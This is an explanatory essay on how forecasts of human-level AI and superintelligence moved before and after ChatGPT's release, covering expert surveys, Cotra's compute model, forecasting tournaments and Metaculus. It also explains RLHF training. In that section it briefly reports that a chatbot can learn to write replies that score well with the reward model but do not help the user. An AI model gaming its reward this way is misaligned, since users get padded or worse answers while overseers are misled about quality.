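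AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the exercise between 12 June and 3 August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. Of about 4,271 researchers contacted, 738 replied. Their responses gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, which the team later recalculated as 2060. AI Impacts described the timeline as eight years shorter than in 2016, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier, or one after the recalculation.

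In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The responses gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but it also gives no sign that researchers were coming to expect such machines sooner.

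### Why two similar questions gave very different dates

In 2016 some respondents got a different question, about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so once HLMI exists, FAOL should exist too or be close. Yet the 50% date for FAOL was 2138, which is 77 years after the date for HLMI.

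The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) grew between 2016 and 2022, as the HLMI date moved slightly earlier and the FAOL date moved 26 years later. The 2022 forecast for FAOL was 2164, more than a century after HLMI, according to Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 survey.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several possibilities:

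- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The FAOL question comes after questions about particular jobs, including one that asks respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines take over.
- Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may answer the FAOL question as if it were about when employers will actually use the machines, although the wording rules this out.

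The answers about particular jobs favour the second explanation. The 2016 survey asked when machines would be able to do the job of an AI researcher, and the median answer was 80 years among respondents educated in Europe, 109 among those educated in Asia and 124 among those educated in North America. All three are far longer than the 45 years for HLMI, which by definition includes AI research. Physical work can't explain the gap, since AI researchers do little of it. It seems more likely that people find it easy to imagine machines doing "every task" in the abstract, and become more cautious when they think about a job they know well.

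The researchers had no single expected date for machines that outperform people at everything. Newspapers and later reports usually quoted only the HLMI date. AI Impacts warned in August 2022 that this date was probably earlier than an estimate combining both questions would be.

### How soon superintelligence would follow

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that their high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that a machine which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. AI Impacts asked a similar question about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The table gives the median answers.

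| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association | 5% | 55% |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

Müller and Bostrom found an overall median estimate of 75% for the chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of human-level AI, and concluded that experts expect it in that period. Much of that confidence came from the AGI group, while the most-cited authors put the chance at 50%.

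The two questions also set different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom required the machine to beat every human in most professions. AI Impacts required it to do so in "all professions", but explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable *or vastly cheaper*. A machine that did every job about as well as people do, for a thousandth of the price, would therefore meet the AI Impacts threshold, though it would not be a superintelligence under any of the definitions from Good to Arbital.

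Experts' answers in 2022 don't yield a median year for superintelligence, and adding thirty years to the HLMI date doesn't produce one. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2059, and the median chance that vastly better machines would follow within thirty years was 60%. If the 60% applies whenever HLMI arrives, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2059 and vastly better machines follow within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The total chance of vastly better machines by 2089 would be higher, because HLMI could arrive after 2059 and be followed quickly, or arrive early and be followed more than thirty years later, but the answers don't show how much higher.

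Researchers were also split on Good's feedback loop. In 2022, AI Impacts asked them about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. A third of respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 46% thought this unlikely, and the rest put the chance at about even.

### Cotra's estimate from computing power

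Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on AI's effects, a system could meet it without matching people at every task, let alone far surpassing them. She released the work in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

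The research group Epoch AI explains the model in two steps. Cotra first estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. She based the first estimate on several ways of counting the computation behind the human brain, because it is the only known example of general intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

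| Basis for the estimate | Typical FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
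| More than any of these | | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The effect is clear at once for a network that predicts the next word, but a network learning to run a company might need the equivalent of years of experience. Cotra considered the amount of experience required her largest source of uncertainty.

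For the second step, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. If the computation needed halves every two and a half years, these trends together multiply the effective computation available for that run by about 2.5 each year. This gave an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

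*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that most of Cotra's premises held up and that her date was too late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. Algorithmic improvements made training about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times she had assumed. With her other trends unchanged, that cuts the time needed to close a millionfold gap from about fifteen years to eight. Cotra had said in the report that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least, but much of the criticism focused on her strange-looking comparisons with brains and evolution.

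She had already revised her forecast by the summer of 2022. Epoch AI lists the new figures as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with the median moving from 2050 to 2040. She moved it partly because larger models had kept improving as she expected and some abilities had arrived sooner. But she had also lowered the threshold from a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does to one that could automate most AI research. The ten-year shift therefore overstates how much AI progress had changed her mind.

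### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament's forecasters last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in time to pay a prize, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports two sets of dates that the forecasters gave directly. One was for "advanced AI", defined as a single publicly known system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, and the nine AI specialists who answered gave the same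 year.

The other direct question was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Because Bostrom, a philosopher, would decide what counted as AGI, forecasters had to guess his standards as well as how the technology would develop.

Hadshar also gives a third set of figures, which no forecaster stated. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that some tournament questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model, such as the future price of computation and how much developers would spend on it. The analysts calculated the figures by putting the superforecasters' answers into the model.

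| | How the figure arose | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI, superforecasters | Stated | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, all experts | Stated | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Enough computation for transformative AI | Inferred from superforecasters' answers | about 3% | about 20% | 61% |

Hadshar's account puts the inferred median at about 2080, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts it at about 2090. The tournament had no question on how much computation a transformative model needs, so the analysts kept Cotra's estimate, and neither year is therefore the superforecasters' opinion. A superforecaster who thought brains were irrelevant would still have influenced the date by predicting the price of chips. The inferred chances for 2030 and 2050 are close to those the superforecasters stated on the question about Bostrom,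 but the two concern different events, so the match only weakly confirms either.

Much of the teams' written argument was about whether models would keep improving predictably as developers made them larger. Those who expected advanced AI early thought this trend would continue and pointed to recent progress. Others expected it to end, so that further advances would need new ideas. Four months of debate narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38%. The spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%, though there were so few of them that one person changing their mind could account for the increase.

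None of these questions was about superintelligence.

### Metaculus's two questions

The Metaculus forecasts followed the news more closely. Both of the site's main questions require a single system to pass every test, so a developer can't bundle separate programs together. For "weakly general" AI, the system must:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
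- get at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Besides passing the two-hour Turing test, a "general" system must assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, average 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

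A system that passed everything on either list would still be far from superintelligent. A student at the 75th percentile in school mathematics is good but not exceptional, and many adults could build the car.

According to 80,000 Hours, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI about fifty years away as recently as 2020. By 11 October 2022, Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 from 314 forecasters, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving by 2025 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2193. For the end of that month, Hadshar gives 2028 for the weakly general system and 2040 for the general one.

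The tournament's definition of "advanced AI" left out Metaculus's model car requirement, and Hadshar ranks the tournament's criteria as the weaker of the two, although 80,000 Hours treats both as the same target. The superforecasters therefore expected an easier system to arrive twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd expected a harder one. The difference in definitions should have made the superforecasters' date earlier, so the gap reflects a disagreement about AI itself.

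### The fall in spring 2022

Much of the change in Metaculus's forecast came within a few weeks. In early April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a language model that could work through multi-step arithmetic and explain jokes, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made realistic pictures from written descriptions. The median forecast for weakly general AI fell from the early 2040s to the mid-2030s. It fell again in May, after DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato did many of these things poorly, but it was directly relevant to the requirement that one system do everything.

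Forecasters also had evidence that they had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI's best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the best model had scored about 7% in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for three years later. On the 57-subject exam that Metaculus also uses, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%. Progress on recognising actions in videos was slightly faster than they expected, and progress on resisting deliberately misleading images was slower, so the surprise came mostly from language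 models.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that summer could see the same results, but their combined date for HLMI was almost the same as in the 2016 survey. They expected some simpler abilities later than the 2016 respondents had. The 2016 group had given AI a 50% chance of writing simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by about 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2022 respondents put that date at around 2027, although programmers could already buy tools that wrote short pieces of code.

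## What ChatGPT was and how it spread

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and asked users to report bad answers (OpenAI, 2022). Its language model came from the GPT-3.5 series, successors to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the public first used ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before, and that the GPT-3.5 models had learned from text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

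### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI had already used the same method, with slightly different data, for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in detail. It takes a model that predicts text and trains it in three further stages.

Text prediction takes by far the most computation. The network processes an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Suppose it gives "Paris" a 20% chance after "The capital of France is". If the real text continues with "Paris", the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that probability slightly higher next time. Grammar, facts and programming all help with prediction, so the network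 learns a good deal of each. Most of ChatGPT's knowledge came from this stage. But a likely continuation of a question isn't always an answer. A model trained on many exam papers may follow one exam question with another.

The next stage was fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. The model being trained learned to predict these conversations as it had learned to predict web pages. For InstructGPT, this stage used only about 13,000 prompts, which was enough to show the model what a helpful answer looks like, though too few to teach it much about the world.

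Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. The trainers therefore ranked several alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. If two replies score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a trainer prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the trainers' choices as closely as possible. One ranking of four replies provides six training pairs. This stage doesn't change the chatbot, but it produces a program that can score far more replies than people could read.

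In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, so the chatbot's replies can become better than the ones in the example conversations. The chatbot can also learn to write replies that score well but are no better for the user. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly on this problem and partly on trainers who preferred long answers.

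Ouyang and colleagues had measured what each training stage added to InstructGPT, though OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT included no such measurements. They asked contractors to compare answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They preferred it about 73% of the time to a model that had learned only from example answers, so the reward model and reinforcement learning together made a large difference. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

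On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. It was no better on two tests of bias, and at first it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Human feedback had made the model much more useful, but there was little sign that it had become more knowledgeable. The contractors might have favoured InstructGPT because they had also supplied the rankings used to train it, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred it about as often.

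ChatGPT still stated falsehoods confidently, and OpenAI said this was hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The example conversations that trainers wrote also misled the model, because they reflected what the trainers knew rather than what the model knew. If a trainer gives the height of a church, for example, a model that doesn't know the height learns to state a number anyway.

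### How much of it was new

Software developers could already pay for most of this ability through OpenAI's API, which let their own programs send requests to its models. VentureBeat reported on launch day that the GPT-3.5 series also included davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback as well. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's training prompts from API customers who were trying out earlier versions of it. Only 8.4% of the prompts in the sample that Ouyang and colleagues classified were chat, while nearly half were requests to write something.

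ChatGPT let anyone use such a model for free, through ordinary conversation rather than clever prompts. It also made fewer obvious mistakes. OpenAI's announcement compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a request about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer noted that he had died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had come.

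In January 2023 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, told reporters that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative", though he said it was well put together, according to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He was right about the techniques, because, as The Decoder points out, Google invented the transformer, the type of network ChatGPT uses, in 2017, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned models with human feedback.

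LeCun also said that Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar models. Popular Science thought he had a good point but asked where those companies' tools were. Meta had released two, with poor results. Carpenter (2023) recalls in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 was by turns incoherent, offensive and conspiracy-minded, and that Meta took down the demo of Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Carpenter credits ChatGPT's success partly to reaching a certain threshold of reliability. That was a technical achievement, even if OpenAI used known methods.

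LeCun's point also matters less to someone who had never used such a model. The Decoder observed that the people ChatGPT amazed were those with no previous contact with AI. Their amazement was reasonable. A lawyer who had last used a chatbot on her bank's website and then watched ChatGPT draft a letter had good evidence that AI could do more than she had thought, however old its methods were. A researcher who had read the InstructGPT paper in March had much less to learn from the release. If people were responding only to new evidence about the technology, the release should have changed the public's expectations more than the experts'.

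People who spent an afternoon with ChatGPT saw what AI could do at the end of 2022 but learned almost nothing about how fast it was improving. ChatGPT's fluent prose also made it seem more reliable than it was.

### Why the response surprised OpenAI

OpenAI's staff thought about the technology much as LeCun did. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that colleagues saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of a "two-year-old technology". The phrase fits GPT-3, from 2020, better than the newer model inside ChatGPT, but it shows how little they thought had changed.

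OpenAI's staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4. In mid-November executives told them to release a chatbot within two weeks, according to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose (reproduced in Picciano, 2023). Some executives feared that a rival would release one first, and they hoped that feedback on an old model would help improve the new one. The Verge (2024) interviewed members of the team and makes the decision sound less abrupt, since much of the system already existed.

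Nick Turley, who managed the project, told Witt, a historian of the chip company Nvidia, that he had expected ChatGPT to last about a month. The plan was to learn from it, shut it down and build the real product. According to a passage from *The Atlantic* that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, other employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

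A few signs had suggested otherwise. The Verge reports that about a tenth of an early test group used the chatbot every day, and that two friends of the team, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company was also paying about 200 people to test it. GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and Brockman and his colleagues saw only flaws in the older GPT-3.5 by comparison. He calls his failure to see that people would want GPT-3.5 his "prediction error".

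People who knew the technology as well as anyone therefore underestimated demand for it by a factor of ten or more. They misjudged what the public would enjoy using, so their error gives little reason to think that AI was more advanced than they believed.

### Counting the users

Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days of its release. OpenAI had the records, so the figure is probably accurate, though nobody outside the company could check it. It apparently includes everyone who signed up, even people who used the chatbot only once.

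The more famous figure, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, came from the bank UBS, not OpenAI. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) took it from a UBS study that relied on traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Similarweb's own article, *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (Carr), carries a disclaimer that its data include estimates and extrapolations. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives 123 million from a UBS note, and calls them "monthly active users" in one place and "monthly unique visitors" in another. The two differ because a person who uses both a phone and an office computer can count as two visitors.

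Roose reported much lower numbers at the start of February. Two people with knowledge of the figures told him ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Similarweb's estimate for roughly the same week was 25 million visits a day. Different definitions of a "user" can't explain a fivefold gap in visits. Roose's figure might have been out of date, but at the 3.4% daily growth Carr reports, it would have to be about seven weeks old to account for the gap. Willison considered the 30 million figure much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

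Even the lower figure meant exceptionally fast growth, since Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million users. UBS relied on the higher figure when it claimed that no consumer internet app had grown faster, and Gizmodo notes that Meta's Threads soon took the record. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so the monthly audience had grown at least twelvefold since January 2023, even if UBS's figure was right.

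### The next four months

Other companies reacted within weeks. Roose writes that Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products. Microsoft reached a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and in February 2023 launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so some people had used it before OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Brockman recalls that it had earned a 5, the top mark, on AP Biology, an American exam that tests school pupils on university-level material. Later that month, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Much of their evidence was informal. They gave the model unusual tasks, such as writing code that draws a unicorn, and judged the results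 themselves. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests exactly because the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released.

Someone who changed their forecast between December 2022 and April 2023 could have been reacting to ChatGPT, to GPT-4, to the sudden investment or to the "Sparks" paper. The Bing chatbot came out only about ten weeks after ChatGPT, and an annual survey can't be used to separate the effects of events so close together.

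OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Without ChatGPT, the public would probably have had access to a better chatbot a few months later. So ChatGPT's release may have affected when people revised their expectations more than how much they revised them. But the release also set off a race for money and customers. If that race made later models arrive earlier, some of the people who began to expect advanced AI sooner were correctly predicting an effect of ChatGPT's success.

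## How expert forecasts moved after the release

Forecasts of human-level AI moved to earlier dates in the year after ChatGPT's release, but on Metaculus most of the change had happened before the release, by the end of October 2022. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had barely changed their forecast by summer 2022, but by October 2023 they had brought it forward by 13 years. That shift is the main evidence that ChatGPT changed expert opinion, although GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, may also have contributed.

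### Metaculus before and after

*The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, lists the Metaculus date for AGI on several days from April 2022 onwards. The dates fit the Metaculus question about weakly general AI. On 3 July, the median forecast was 21 March 2029. On 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's release, it was 30 October 2027. The blogger wondered whether ChatGPT had made a difference and concluded, "If so, not by much."

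The log has no readings between July and December, so some of that 17-month change could have happened before the release. Hadshar gives 2028 as the median on 31 October. The median therefore moved by between two and fourteen months over the next six weeks, and ChatGPT was available for only the last nine days of that period.

*Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) gives a median forecast of 2040 for the harder question, on general AI, as of November 2022. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives forecasts for both that question and the easier one, from shortly after GPT-4's release and from about a year earlier.

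| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2022 (approximate) | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | No reading |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The Decoder correctly reported that the forecast date for general AI had moved about 25 years earlier within a year, but about 17 years of that shift came before ChatGPT's release. The date for weakly general AI moved nearly 17 years earlier, with about 14 years of that shift coming before the release.

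In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander traced the median forecast on the weakly general question from its start. It began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, climbed most of the way back and then dropped steeply around April 2022. He found that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it very much, which is a fair description of this easier question. But the median for the harder question moved another eight or nine years earlier between November 2022 and the following spring. There are no readings from the winter, so nobody can tell how much of that shift came before GPT-4.

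Trend lines fitted to the series can also mislead. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the new dates on 24 March, ten days after GPT-4's release. A commenter then fitted a straight line to the forecasts for general AI and found that the forecast date had moved earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, which implied that AGI would arrive in October 2025. Using only the forecasts made since the start of 2022, the same commenter got a rate of 16 years per year and an arrival date of 31 October 2023. Another commenter replied that one sharp drop in early 2022, followed by a slow and noisy decline, described the data just as well. Later forecasts have fitted that description better, since 80,000 Hours reports that the median was still 2031 in December 2024.

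Metaculus forecasters also estimated the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence. A commenter on Leong's post gave the median as 42.6 months. Weakly general AI was then forecast to be a little over two years away, which would put superintelligence around the end of 2028. That is some four years before the 2033 forecast for general AI, which would have to pass a two-hour Turing test and build a model car. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and the questions had different forecasters and criteria, but a contradiction this large suggests that the community had no consistent view of what would follow AGI.

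### The same forecasters, before and after

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, and its organisers sent participants a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. According to Hadshar's figures, 78 of the 80 superforecasters replied, but only 59 of the 89 experts did. Respondents were not competing for a prize and did not discuss the questions with one another, and some may have answered before ChatGPT came out.

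Only one question about AI timelines appeared in both the tournament and the survey. Participants estimated the chance that, in some year by 2100, the world economy would be more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

| Group | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI specialists | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

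The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The experts' figures fell, but most of the experts who answered the survey had not answered this question in the tournament, so the fall doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

Survey participants also estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% jump in output. The median estimates were 3.8% among superforecasters, 16% among all experts and 15% among AI specialists. All three are higher than the same groups' estimates for 2100, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. When the question mentioned AI, the AI specialists gave three times the probability for a period thirty years shorter. If wording alone can change estimates this much, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect from ChatGPT.

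The forecasting group Samotsvety came to expect AGI sooner. In late 2022 it gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within twenty years. On 21 January 2023, eight of its members estimated when an AI would pass a Turing test in which judges try to unmask it and the human it competes against is in the top 5% for knowledge and can consult experts. Their average forecasts were 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which implies about 50% by late 2042, when the earlier forecast's twenty-year period ends.

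Members' dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group reports the average, 2041, which is later than the median of 2038 because two members gave much later dates than the rest.

Samotsvety's members said they changed their forecasts because they had spent more time on the question and relied less on general base rates. They also cited their heavy use of the latest systems, what other people were building with them, and reports that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions in OpenAI. The first two reasons have nothing to do with recent events, and the group didn't say how much each reason mattered. Their change is the clearest among forecasters polled close to the release, but it comes from eight people whose record is mostly on questions that resolve within a year.

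### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

Grace and colleagues sent their third survey to 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. The table shows the results of all three surveys. The dates for 2016 and 2022 are the team's recalculated ones, which differ slightly from those they first published.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
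|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% date | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in about fourteen months. The date for a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027. The date for full automation of labour fell by 48 years, but more than half of that fall only reversed the rise between 2016 and 2022.

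The question format still had a large effect. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected HLMI in 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it in 34. But even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues found in 2022 for both formats combined, so the format can't explain the change. The larger sample doesn't seem to explain it either. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the full group.

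The date is much less certain than the change. Adamczewski found in the raw 2023 answers that respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of 30%. When he combined the questions on tasks and occupations and used medians, he got a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the published date for HLMI. The 2022 survey used the same questions and methods, so these quirks probably affected it in much the same way and should largely cancel out in the difference between the two surveys' dates.

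Forecasts for particular tasks also moved. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. That is much smaller than the 13-year shift for HLMI, but respondents had already expected most of the tasks within a few years. If respondents in 2022 expected AI to do a task by 2029, and those in 2023 expected it by 2028, the expected wait fell from seven years to five, or by 29%. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by 35%. The waits for the tasks and for HLMI therefore probably shrank by similar proportions.

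Researchers' expectations of how quickly vastly better machines would follow HLMI didn't change between 2022 and 2023. If they came to expect superintelligence sooner, it was because they expected HLMI sooner.

By October 2023, respondents had also seen GPT-4, Google's chatbot Bard, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two widely publicised open letters about AI, so the survey can't isolate ChatGPT's effect.

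### Milestones that arrived early

Some of the 2022 respondents' forecasts were wrong by the end of that year. Alexander and two other judges reviewed the survey's 32 milestones and decided that ChatGPT, released about four months after the survey closed, had reached five of them. The table lists these five and one more that the judges dated to 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
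|---|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no single right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
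| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Alexander admits that the grading is hard and subjective. Some of the verdicts are generous, since ChatGPT in 2022 often confidently made up facts, which an expert with a search engine would rarely do. Moving one or two of these dates to 2023 or 2024 would still leave most of the 2022 forecasts too late.

Respondents had also overlooked things AI had already done. In 2022, they expected to wait until 2027 for a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* before it managed any other task on the list, but no AI had done so when Alexander wrote.

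He suggests that many respondents give a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, and give a similar number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. Giving a similar number each time did no harm in 2016, when the milestones were several years away, but by 2022 several were only months away.

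The 2022 respondents had not yet taken into account the results that had already moved Metaculus forecasts that spring, so at least part of the 13-year shift in 2023 was a late reaction to those results.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both publicly changed their minds. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and that he obviously no longer did. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dates his change of view to 2022. He worked at Google at the time, so he had ways other than ChatGPT to learn what large language models could do.

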